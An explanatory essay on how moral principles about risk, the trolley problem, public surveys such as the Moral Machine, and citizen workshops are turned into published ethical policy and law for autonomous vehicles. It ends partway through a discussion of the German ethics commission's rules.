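# Turning Moral Principles into a Published Ethical Policy for Autonomous Vehicles

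## What an ethical policy for autonomous vehicles is

An ethical policy for autonomous vehicles is a short published document on how vehicles without a human driver should treat the people on and beside the road. It consists of general requirements, for instance that protecting human life comes before protecting property, or that a vehicle must not treat people differently because of their age. The German government's ethics commission published twenty such rules in 2017, and an expert group of the European Commission later published twenty recommendations. The software in a vehicle works with probabilities, distances and weights, which it recalculates many times a minute, so somebody has to translate the general requirements into these quantities.

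An autonomous vehicle (AV) drives itself without a human watching the road. Engineers sort driving automation into six levels defined by SAE International, an automotive engineering association that writes technical standards, in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 (no driving automation), the human does all the driving. At Level 1 (driver assistance), the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 (partial automation), it handles both while the driver keeps watch. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task. A Level 3 system (conditional automation) may still prompt a person to take over, a Level 4 system (high automation) needs no human within the conditions it was designed for, and a Level 5 system (full automation) would need no human anywhere. The level describes the feature in use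 rather than the car, so the same car can run at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 0 in a side street.

Some critics object to the word "autonomous". Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, points out that lawyers and philosophers use "autonomy" to mean self-government, which a car following its makers' programming does not have. Official texts often use "automated" or "self-driving" instead.

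Such vehicles are in daily commercial use. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened its driverless service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing it to 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

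### How the software picks a movement

An autonomous vehicle's software generates many candidate trajectories, each consisting of a path and the speeds along it over the next few seconds. It compares them, carries out the first moment of the best one, and then repeats the process. It does not look up answers in a stored list of situations.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) published a planner whose workings anyone can inspect in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. A neural network first predicts the most likely path of each of the other road users, with a probability distribution around it, since a cyclist may ride straight on or swerve. The planner then samples a set of trajectories for the AV and calculates the risk each one poses to every person nearby. Next it sorts the trajectories into classes of acceptability, partly by whether anyone's risk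 exceeds a set maximum. It takes the best class that contains any trajectories, scores each one on a combination of risk, progress towards the destination and comfort, and chooses the one with the best score. If no trajectory meets the normal standard, the planner scores them on risk alone.

Commercial systems do comparable work with more machine learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component called the World Decoder, which predicts the behaviour of other road users, generates trajectories and supplies signals for checking them. Such a system presumably learns much of the balance between road users in training, and engineers may never have written that balance down as a formula.

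A planner must allow some risk, because a car that took none would stay parked. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. The choice of trajectory determines who bears the risk.

### A pedestrian, a truck and a gap

Suppose an AV carrying one passenger has to pass between a truck on its left and a pedestrian walking along the edge of the road on its right. How much room should it leave on each side?

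Risk, in the sense that engineers and most policies give it, has two parts: the probability of a collision, c, and the harm the collision would do to a particular person, h. Multiplied together they give that person's risk:

r = c × h

Harm is scored from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst possible), and physics makes it very unequal between the parties to a collision. In the harm model that Geisslinger and colleagues use, each party's change in speed depends on the other party's share of their combined mass. When a 1.5-tonne car hits a 15-tonne truck, the car takes about 91% of the total change in speed. When the same car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian takes about 95% and has no bodywork to protect her.

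Here are two paths the AV might take, with invented figures. Collisions and risks are both given per million passes.

- Nearer the truck: pedestrian 10 × 0.8 = 8; passenger 20 × 0.3 = 6.
- Nearer the pedestrian: pedestrian 20 × 0.8 = 16; passenger 10 × 0.3 = 3.

The chance of hitting something is the same on both lines, 30 in a million, but the second line halves the passenger's risk and doubles the pedestrian's. A company that considered only its customers' safety would choose the second line. One that minimized everyone's combined risk would choose the first (14 against 19), and one that cared only about the number of crashes would have no reason to prefer either. All three are ethical rules, whether or not the company calls them that.

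The example is close to real engineering. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same situation with a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a Google patent on lane positioning under which a car could either move away from a truck and towards a smaller car for its own safety, or keep a wider gap from road users who are easily hurt. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge, 2024) takes up the US Department of Transportation's general point that programming can create a decision rule with ethical consequences even where nobody intended one.

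An engineer might reply that the car should just minimise the chance of a collision and leave ethics alone. That is a respectable position, but it is also a choice, and apparently not one that most people would make. Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 people in Germany to place an AV between two other road users on a screen, with the lowest chance of a crash in the middle. On average they moved it away from the middle and towards the car with fewer people in it, and they did so even when they imagined themselves riding in the AV. (Every crash in the survey killed everyone involved, so it measured how people count heads and could not show how they treat fragility.)

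In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) simulated 683 traffic scenarios with three planners. One minimised only the risk to the AV, another minimised only the risk to everyone else, and the third minimised the average of the two. Compared with the planner that considered only the AV, the averaging planner raised the AV's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The planner that considered only others produced the highest total risk, because it shifted so much risk onto the AV. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and never reacted, so the percentages may not carry over to real streets. The broader finding, that a planner can reduce the risk to others while adding little to the AV's, seems to me more reliable. Tolksdorf and colleagues note that, at present, the designer mainly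 sets this balance.

### Two families of moral theory, and the trolley problem

Arguments about where the balance should lie draw on two families of moral theory. In consequentialist theories, whether an act is right depends on its results. Utilitarianism, the best-known of these, defines the right act as the one that produces the greatest total welfare, which on the road usually means the least total harm. In duty-based (deontological) theories, some acts are wrong even when they would produce better overall results. In the version that goes back to Immanuel Kant, nobody may use a person merely as a means to someone else's good.

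Consequentialism translates fairly naturally into software as a quantity to minimise, and duties as limits that no trajectory may cross. Both go wrong when programmers take them literally. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) considers a car under a strict duty never to injure a human being. The car could not brake hard to avoid a crash, because braking might give its passengers whiplash, and it might never set out at all. A car that only minimised expected injury, if forced to hit one of two motorcyclists, would steer towards the one wearing a helmet, which would punish him for his caution.

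The two families conflict most sharply in the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway tram is heading for five workers, and the driver can steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the choice to a bystander at a switch, and compared it with pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the tram. Most people accept turning the tram but reject pushing the man, though both actions kill one person to save five.

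Kirchmair stresses that Foot and Thomson took the verdicts on their cases as given. The "problem" was to explain why such similar cases get different verdicts, not to decide what to do, a point that popular accounts tend to omit. Deriving a program for cars from the answer "turn the tram" therefore skips the part that philosophers found difficult.

The tram story is also a poor model of driving. Geisslinger and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, list three differences: the deaths in the story are certain, there are only two options, and the story often leaves out how the danger arose and who was to blame. Goodall describes a traffic case in which an AV is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into its lane. The AV can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus swerves back and causes a worse one if it does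 not. To compare these options, the software would multiply each possible outcome's severity by its probability and add up the results. The main technical difficulty is estimating the probabilities, while the main moral difficulty is setting the severities, because a programmer must put injury, death and damage on one scale months or years before the bus appears.

Dilemma situations, in which every available trajectory is expected to harm someone, are rare. Kirchmair thinks they are still worth a rule because even extraordinary cases will occur across millions of vehicles, and because the law could treat a human driver's split-second reaction as fate but cannot treat a program that way. The European expert group regarded dilemmas as the extreme end of ordinary risk management. On that view, the bus on the bridge and the pedestrian beside the truck raise the same question, with larger numbers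 in the bus case, and a policy that covered only the bus would leave out nearly all driving.

### Writers, readers and the chain from finding to behaviour

Governments usually have a commission write the policy. Germany's included lawyers and philosophers, and was chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Standards bodies also write their own texts. Carmakers could in principle decide everything themselves, but Kirchmair argues that they must not, because the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life and private companies have no authority to settle in advance who will live. He is referring to a Mercedes representative's announcement that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety ahead of the safety of others, such as pedestrians.

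A policy may serve up to three purposes. Developers can use it as guidance when they design a planner. Regulators can use it as a standard when they approve or refuse vehicles, and must do so if legislation makes it binding. Members of the public, most of whom never agreed to share the street with AVs, can learn from it how the vehicles are supposed to behave toward them. One policy cannot easily serve all three purposes. A promise that AVs will pose no "unreasonable" risk, a phrase common in the standards that Poszler and colleagues survey, may be clear enough for a passer-by but is too vague for a developer to program.

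Turning a moral conclusion into a car's behavior usually takes several documents, written by different people. The example of the pedestrian beside the truck illustrates them.

| Link in the chain | What it is | The pedestrian's case |
|---|---|---|
| Normative finding | A reasoned conclusion about what ought to be done | People who bring little danger to the road should not bear a large share of it |
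| Policy requirement | One sentence of a published policy | AVs should adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users |
| Legal rule | A provision that binds makers or operators | Where a life is at risk either way, people outside the car must not rank below its occupants |
| Technical specification | An instruction that engineers can build and test | Sort road users into pedestrians, cyclists and motor vehicles, and weight the risk to each |
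| Numerical parameter | A value in the software | Pedestrian 1.0, cyclist 0.8, motor vehicle 0.5 |
| Observed behaviour | What the vehicle does on the road | The gap, in centimetres, between car and pedestrian |

The policy requirement is one of the European recommendations that Krügel and Uhl summarise. The legal rule comes from a 2022 German decree, which Kirchmair quotes. The specification and the weights come from Poszler and colleagues, who offer the numbers only as examples.

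No row of this table follows from the row above it by logic alone. The European recommendation is compatible with a weight of 0.8 for cyclists, but also with 0.6 or 1.0. A legislature can also drop what a commission proposed, as the German one did with a general ban on offsetting (weighing some people's lives against others'). The links also don't always come in order. Poszler and colleagues mention that EU legislation gives an example figure of one death in ten million hours of driving, so a number can enter at the level of law.

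A car can run without a normative finding or a published policy. Its planner must still leave some gap beside a pedestrian, and if no one has decided how wide that gap should be, the car uses the engineers' default.

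## Gathering and screening moral views

People drafting a policy need evidence and arguments to replace the engineers' default with a decision that somebody can defend. Online surveys show how large numbers of people rank one consideration against another, and driving simulators show how people react at the wheel. Court cases and lawyers' hypotheticals show how a legal system has judged comparable choices, while ethical theories supply reasons for and against a choice. Workshops give participants time to learn about the subject before they answer. Any of these sources can mislead a drafter who accepts it uncritically, and some of the best-known findings change when researchers ask the question differently.

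### The Moral Machine

One of the largest collections of moral opinion comes from the Moral Machine, a website that opened to the public in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw a self-driving car that would kill one group of one to five characters if it stayed on course and another group if it swerved. The visitor then clicked on the preferred outcome.

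Each session had 13 dilemmas, one of which the software generated entirely at random. The other twelve tested six factors, with two dilemmas for each: the characters' gender, age, fitness, social status and number, and whether they were humans or pets. Three more factors varied at random throughout: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Because all nine factors varied together, Awad and colleagues could use conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor shifts people's choices, averaged over the others.

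The shift for age was 0.49, meaning that visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Because one group's survival meant the other's death, visitors saved the younger group in about three choices out of four. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were comparably strong. Visitors also favoured people crossing legally and, less consistently across countries, people of higher status, fit people and women. They slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers and to let the car stay on course.

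The strength of these preferences varied by region. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by similarity, which produced Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster, mostly Latin America and countries with French influence, had a stronger preference for women and a weaker one for humans over pets. People from countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

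A drafter can use such results mainly to see which rules people will resist. For instance, the German ban on distinguishing between people by personal features contradicts one of the three strongest preferences in the data. Awad and colleagues conclude that a government with such a rule must be able to explain it when a car kills a child, but not that Germany should drop the ban.

The experiment has two limits that matter for drafting. Visitors chose to take part, so they do not represent any country's population. The experiment also presented every character's identity and fate as certain, which they never are for a planner. The AV passing between a pedestrian and a truck chooses between risks of a few in a million, and the 39.61 million decisions do not show how much extra risk its passenger should accept to halve the pedestrian's. Krügel and Uhl's lane-positioning survey is closer to what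 an engineer needs, although it was far smaller and covered only Germany.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

The year before the website opened, three of its creators asked a narrower question, whether a car should sacrifice its own passenger to save a larger number of people outside it. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) report six online surveys of US residents that they ran between June and November 2015. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

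In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), their median answer was 85. The second survey, with 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved.

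In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding in the car with another person, sometimes a family member. Even with a relative on board, they rated the sacrifice above the midpoint for morality. But when Bonnefon and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to buy each type of car, the median answer was 50 out of 100 for one that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten others received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

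Economists and psychologists call this a social dilemma because everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each person gains by leaving cooperation to others. The usual remedy is a law, but average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in the last two surveys. Among the 393 people in the sixth survey, the median reported likelihood of buying an AV was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that a rule to minimise casualties could increase deaths overall if it kept people in more dangerous human-driven cars for longer.

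A drafter who read only the first survey would tell manufacturers to minimise casualties, but might put passengers first, as the Mercedes representative promised, after reading only the purchase questions. Bonnefon and colleagues expected the purchase figures to shift as the public got used to the subject. Those figures also concern buying a car, and it is unclear how far they apply to a robotaxi, which a company programs and a passenger hires for a short trip.

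### Three ways of asking

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to pick one group or the other. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested what happens when people can decline to discriminate. It surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched the two populations, about how manufacturers should program AVs. About half had to choose between, for example, saving men and saving women, while the others could also choose to treat both equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.

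In *Reply to*, which *Nature* published alongside the criticism, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording. The first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. An equally accurate description of the third would be a car that kills men and women indiscriminately, and presumably fewer people would choose it. Bigman and Gray had tried a less comfortable wording in a second study, in which the car decides whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions but remained at 92.6% for gender.

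Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders after finishing a session to state how much each factor should matter. The middle position meant equal treatment. The sliders started at positions that the software had estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answers. To check for this, they looked separately at visitors who had moved a given slider and found much the same pattern.

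| Factor | Forced choice (Awad and colleagues) | Equal treatment offered (Bigman and Gray) | Sliders (Awad and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Save more | Save more | Save more |
| Age | Save the young | Equal | Save the young |
| Crossing legally | Save the lawful | Equal, but 53.1% save the lawful in the reworded study | Save the lawful |
| Social status | Save higher status | Equal | Equal |
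| Gender | Save women | Equal | Equal |

Only the preference for saving more lives persists under all three methods. The preferences about gender and status seem to result largely from forcing participants to choose. The results on age conflict, since about three in four forced choices favoured the young, while about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted young and old treated equally. Either figure would look decisive if a commission reported it alone.

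### Simulators and court cases

Besides surveying people's views about cars, researchers have tested what people do at the wheel. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) reports a virtual-reality driving simulation with 216 people in Germany, 189 of whom were included in the analysis. Obstacles, usually people, appeared in both lanes, and the driver had four seconds to change lane or stay. The display went black just before the impact. Participants took the victims' age into account, steered onto a pavement if that saved more lives, and were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves.

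That willingness contrasts with the reluctance to buy a self-sacrificing car, and it is hard to know which to believe. The participants were 24 years old on average, most were at a university, and nobody was in danger. A simulator also measures how people react in four seconds, which may be a poor guide to what they would want a manufacturer to program. Still, it can show which stated preferences people would abandon under pressure.

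Lawyers have much older examples. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop in time but can steer so that he kills one person instead of others. In 1951 Hans Welzel, a criminal lawyer, described a railway official who diverts a runaway freight wagon away from a crowded passenger train and onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Neither jurist thought the man in his example deserved punishment. The German ethics commission treated Welzel's case as the trolley problem.

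Kirchmair warns against treating these verdicts as instructions for programming cars. Kohler and Welzel asked whether a court should punish one individual after the event, whereas a legislature regulating AVs has to decide in advance, for everyone, what the vehicles will do. A court can spare the railway official because of the pressure he was under without recommending his choice to other officials. A rule for AVs does recommend a choice, and the vehicles carry it out every time the situation arises. Kirchmair does not dismiss the legal cases altogether, since the lawyers' reasons may still be useful if a drafter remembers that they were about whether to punish someone.

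### Whether a majority makes a rule right

Even if the surveys all agreed, a drafter would still need an argument for turning a common preference into a rule. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that the Moral Machine did not test for ethnicity. Smaller studies have found that many people would save compatriots before foreigners, and that some discriminate by race. If millions of visitors had preferred to save their own ethnic group, no government should have programmed cars accordingly. The philosopher John Harris went further and called the Moral Machine's work "useless" for deciding how cars should behave.

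Bergmann and colleagues make a point that goes back to David Hume, that no description of what people think entails a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Such a conclusion also requires a moral premise, for example that a policy should respect widely held views unless they are prejudiced. People can dispute that premise, and a drafter should state it.

Leaving the question to moral theory has problems too. Utilitarians would turn Foot's tram towards the one worker, some deontologists would not, and a strict egalitarian might toss a coin. A minister who relied on experts could pick the ones who agreed with her. Savulescu and colleagues add that the theories themselves rest partly on intuitions about cases, in practice those of a small number of philosophers. There is evidence that a change of wording can sway philosophers too.

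Kirchmair takes a similar position on the law. He grants that surveys alone cannot determine how to program a car, but where studies validly show a strong tendency in lay opinion, he thinks ignoring it would be "throwing the baby out with the bathwater". His example is offsetting, which means weighing lives against each other. Most German legal scholars read the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a strict ban on offsetting, while lay people in study after study would save the larger group. Kirchmair thinks this disagreement is a reason to re-examine the scholars' position, especially in countries whose constitutions contain no such guarantee. He also expects trouble if the public finds cars that follow the ban unacceptable.

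Kirchmair adds the condition that the surveys must be of good quality. Foot and Thomson were puzzled because people's verdicts on sacrificing one life to save five change with small changes in the circumstances. A survey that varies only the number of victims cannot detect this, and a legislature that relied on it might permit the equivalent of pushing a man off a bridge to save five others. Kirchmair's argument is strongest where the law has no settled answer and needs one. It is weaker as a reason to override an existing right, since rights exist partly to protect people from majorities.

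### Screening a preference, step by step

If lay opinion should influence a policy but not determine it, the drafter needs a way to screen it. Savulescu and colleagues adapt reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls. In Rawls's version, a person compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles, and revises whichever is less credible until the two fit together. The collective version has five steps, starting with the public's judgements and ending with a policy.

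1. Collect data on what the public thinks about the specific technology.
2. Screen the data. Discard answers that depend on the wording, the order of the questions or a passing mood. Check that respondents understood the question, had time to think and represent the population, and compare what they say with what people do.
3. Test each remaining preference against the main ethical theories.
4. Deliberate, first with groups of citizens where possible, and then among policymakers, ethicists, lawyers and technical experts.
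5. Formulate a policy and submit it to the ordinary democratic process.

Savulescu and colleagues illustrate the comparison in step 2 with a medical example. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do. A policy based on the surveys alone would rely on people's inaccurate predictions of their own choices.

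Step 3 follows a rule of thumb. If most reasonable moral theories reject a preference, it is dropped, however popular it is. If several theories support it and the public shares it, there is a strong case for letting it shape policy. If the theories disagree, no set rule applies, and public opinion gets more weight than it otherwise would.

The preference for saving more lives passes the screening because it holds up when the question is asked in different ways. Utilitarians support it because more survivors usually means more welfare. Contractualists, who ask which rule people would agree to under fair conditions, support it too. In Rawls's version, people choose without knowing who they will turn out to be. Suppose a car must hit either one person or a group of five, and you are equally likely to be any of the six. Your chance of survival is 5 in 6 if the car spares the five, 1 in 6 if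 it spares the one, and 1 in 2 if it tosses a coin, so you would choose the rule that spares the five.

A strict Kantian rejects the trade and would prefer the coin toss, which gives everyone the same chance. Savulescu and colleagues reply that hardly anyone accepts this. In an earlier study, 109 people were asked about a similar choice in intensive care, and only two wanted to toss a coin to decide between saving one life and saving five. The preference is accepted because two theories and nearly all of the public support it.

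The preference for saving women over men fails the screening, however much public support it has. Utilitarians have no general reason to expect more welfare from saving a woman, a contractualist who did not know their own sex would want equal chances, and a Kantian rejects the distinction. The preference for saving the young remains undecided because the theories disagree. Utilitarians and probably contractualists would give some weight to the years a person has left, but Kantians would give none. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that large age gaps might count, such as between a ten-year-old and an eighty-year-old, while small ones might not.

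The procedure's main merit is that it makes a drafter give reasons, but the examples also show weaknesses. Savulescu and colleagues accepted the Moral Machine's data in their screening because no demographic group had opposite preferences, and because visitors who saw only the pictures made similar choices to those who also read the descriptions. Neither check can detect a fault that affects all respondents equally, such as the lack of an option to treat people the same.

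The second weakness is that the outcome depends on who selects the theories and how much weight each one gets. The Kantian objection to counting lives failed because two other theories opposed it. In Germany, where most constitutional lawyers hold something close to the Kantian view, a commission following the same five steps could reasonably reach the opposite result. The accepted preference is also only a normative finding. It implies that the number of lives matters, but leaves open whether a car may swerve into a bystander to save more people.

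### Six workshops on "careful and competent"

The fourth step requires people who have had time to think, and the British government recently brought some together. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised AVs to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes "careful and competent" as the existing legal benchmark for human driving. But what do non-lawyers take it to mean?

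The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk. Each place had one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers. Participants discussed road safety, watched a video about AVs, questioned an expert and heard about the benchmark. They then worked in groups to sort driving scenarios and decide which kinds of evidence would convince them that an AV was safe. They filled in a survey before and after the workshop.

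Most participants thought the "careful and competent" benchmark reasonable, but many found the wording vague. One driver in Stirling complained of "15 different opinions about what it means". In every location, most of the drivers believed that most people on the road were already careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. If most drivers already meet the standard, it is not much higher than average. Participants rejected average driving as a target for AVs, and they accepted "careful and competent" only once they understood it to mean better than average.

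The researchers helped participants reach that understanding by showing them a graph of driving quality that placed the careful and competent driver above the average one. The report acknowledges that this may have produced more support than the phrase alone would have. The workshops are therefore good evidence that people want AVs to drive better than the average human, but weaker evidence that they endorse the phrase in the Act, since someone who reads it without the graph may well take it to mean ordinary driving.

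Participants also described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and leaving space, and rarely in terms of crash rates. They trusted independent certification and real-world safety data most, and distrusted information directly from manufacturers. A drafter would be very unlikely to learn this by making people choose between two groups of victims.

Workshops have their own distortions, because groups are small and the organisers choose the experts, scenarios and graphs. People who cannot easily travel are among those with the most to gain from AVs, but non-drivers around Acle had trouble getting to the venue, and only 11 came. An earlier British exercise gave participants more time, with over 150 people in five places attending three workshops each in late 2018, according to Traverse's *CAV public acceptability dialogue*.

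### Ethical goal functions

Even a well-run workshop produces moral views in words, but a vehicle's planning software needs quantities. A British project called Ethical Roads tried to narrow that gap using the idea of an ethical goal function, a mathematical description of what a society wants from a system's behaviour, which the AI researchers Aliman and Kester had proposed in 2019. In *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) argue that AVs need such a function because a car that only learns from examples of driving will not learn the values behind them and cannot justify its actions after a crash. People have to write the function, and the communities where the vehicles operate should have a say in it. It could differ from place to place and change over time, and manufacturers could still offer sportier or gentler driving styles within its limits.

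The project's method began with an online survey about a self-driving shuttle bus in a city. Respondents rated their agreement with 30 statements on a scale from 0 to 10, and Reed and colleagues analysed 1,502 sets of answers. They linked 28 of the statements, positively or negatively, to one or more of eight factors: mobility, legality, trust, passengers' safety, other people's safety, cost, fairness and urban design. For example, one statement was that the bus should take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian even at the risk of injuring passengers. A rating of 7 for this statement added 7 to the score for other people's safety and subtracted 7 from the score for passengers' safety. Averaging over the statements gave each factor a score between −10 and +10.

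Safety, legality and trust scored as the most important factors, and cost as the least. The ranking calls for some caution because the scores depend partly on each factor's mix of positive and negative statements. Someone who answered 5 to every statement would be expressing no opinion, yet their answers would give a score of 2.5 to a factor with three positive statements and one negative, and 0 to a factor with two of each. A separate exercise in which people ranked the factors directly offers some protection against this.

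Reed and colleagues then discussed the results with 15 people in two workshops of about three hours each. From the survey and the workshops together they derived "ethical red lines", points on which there was broad agreement:

- AVs should make the roads safer.
- Clear laws should govern how they operate.
- They should never accept extra danger for the sake of speed or lower costs.
- They should protect all road users equally.
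- Their operators may share data with insurers, the police and similar bodies, if they do so openly and respect privacy law.

The two groups disagreed on one important matter, whether an AV may break the rules of the road. People in the workshops strongly suggested that it must always obey them. Survey respondents agreed, by an average of 7.3 out of 10, that the bus should break a rule if that would avoid a collision, for instance by crossing double white lines to miss a pedestrian. They were about as firmly against breaking one merely to avoid holding up traffic. Reed and colleagues suspect that people understood the scenarios differently, and propose showing them simulated vehicles and asking which behaviour is acceptable.

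That proposal is probably the project's most useful result for engineers. The red lines are requirements stated in words, and nobody has yet turned them into a function. Equal protection, for example, could mean giving everyone the same distance, or giving a pedestrian more distance so that her risk is no higher than a driver's. People watching a simulated bus pass at various distances could at least show where they begin to object.

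### Signs that a drafter did this badly

Readers of a finished policy seldom see the surveys and discussions behind it, but they can still spot some faults, such as using a consultation as a substitute for hearing from the public. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises 80 responses to a call for evidence on the safety principles. Of these, 65 came from organisations, including nine insurers and seven vehicle or technology companies, and no disability group replied. Such responses are valuable on technical points, but the department evidently saw that they were not enough, since it commissioned the workshops to hear from the public directly.

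Another fault is reporting a percentage without saying what was asked or who was surveyed. Savulescu and colleagues, who are careful elsewhere, write that the 76% figure for people who favoured saving the most lives came from a body of 2,000 responses. The figure comes from Bonnefon and colleagues' first survey, in which 182 people weighed one passenger's life against ten pedestrians' lives.

The timing of a consultation can also limit what participants are able to change. By the time the British workshops met, Parliament had put "careful and competent" into law. Participants could influence how the government explained and measured the standard but could not replace it, and several would have preferred a higher one. A government that presents such a consultation as public consent to the standard is claiming too much.

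A policy that lists the preferences its authors adopted but not the ones they rejected is also a bad sign. Any large survey will turn up some views that a decent policy must leave out, so the authors either screened the views without saying how or did not screen them at all. Where a rule appears to rest on a poll, one can ask its authors whether they would have written the opposite rule if the poll had gone the other way. If so, they have reported a preference and have not yet made a normative finding.

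## Drafting the rules: the German code and what became law

Part of the argument behind a normative finding can get lost when someone writes the finding as a policy requirement, and more can get lost when a legislature turns that requirement into law. Germany is a good case for studying both steps because its ethics commission published its arguments with its twenty rules, and the government later published its reasons for the statute.

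### Fourteen members and nine months

The federal transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, set up the commission in 2016 and asked it for ethical guidelines on automated and connected driving. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) lists fourteen members. Besides Di Fabio, the chair, they included professors of law and philosophy, an auxiliary bishop, a retired federal prosecutor, and the heads of the ADAC motoring club and the national federation of consumer organisations, but nobody from an organisation of pedestrians or cyclists. Two members came from carmakers: Renata Jungo Brüngger, from the management board of Daimler (the maker of Mercedes), and Ulrich Eichhorn, head of research and development at Volkswagen.

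The commission first met on 30 September 2016 and published its report in June 2017. In between, its members held five plenary meetings, questioned outside experts and test-drove experimental vehicles. Five working groups prepared the material, and the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf chaired the one on unavoidable harm. The commission's account of its procedure mentions no survey or workshop with the public. Five meetings were few for a subject that German criminal lawyers had been arguing about since Kohler's article of 1915. The longest part of the report is titled "Outcome of the discussions and unresolved issues".

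### Rule 2: a goal

Rule 2 puts the protection of individuals before all other utilitarian considerations and sets the objective of reducing harm until none remains. It also makes licensing AVs conditional on "a positive balance of risks", meaning less harm than human driving causes.

This provision sets developers a goal without specifying how close they must come to it, so a vehicle that still occasionally injures people does not breach the provision. This is confirmed by Rule 3, under which unavoidable residual risks do not rule out AVs as long as the balance of risks is positive.

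The commission's argument for the rule rests mostly on the benefits of AVs. It compared them with electronically controlled lifts, which eliminated jobs and frightened people at first but are now among the safest means of transport. It thought the expected gains in safety, mobility and time outweighed the risks at first sight, at least from a purely utilitarian perspective. It then asked how far people should hand themselves over to machines, and concluded in Rule 6 that a legal duty to use AVs would be ethically questionable even if they were safer.

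The two halves of Rule 2 can conflict. The first puts individuals ahead of utilitarian calculation, but the second relies on a balance of risks, a total that can fall while some individuals become less safe. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and AVs would kill 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Deaths fall from 100 to 70, so the balance is positive, yet a quarter more pedestrians die. Hölzer (2025), a doctoral researcher in Hamburg who also works on driving ethics for Mercedes-Benz, warns in *Enter Technico* of this kind of shift from occupants to vulnerable road users. Rule 2 does not specify whose risk has to fall or which human drivers are the comparison. Participants in the British workshops on "careful and competent" driving also struggled with the second question.

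### Rule 7: a priority order

Once a dangerous situation has become unavoidable, Rule 7 gives human life top priority. As far as the technology allows, the vehicle must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents personal injury.

A priority order is easier to program than a goal. The planner can compare trajectories by the injuries they are likely to cause, and consider property damage only when the likely injuries are equal. Restricting the rule to unavoidable danger keeps it sensible. Taken literally in everyday driving, it would justify wrecking any number of parked cars to slightly reduce the chance of a bruise.

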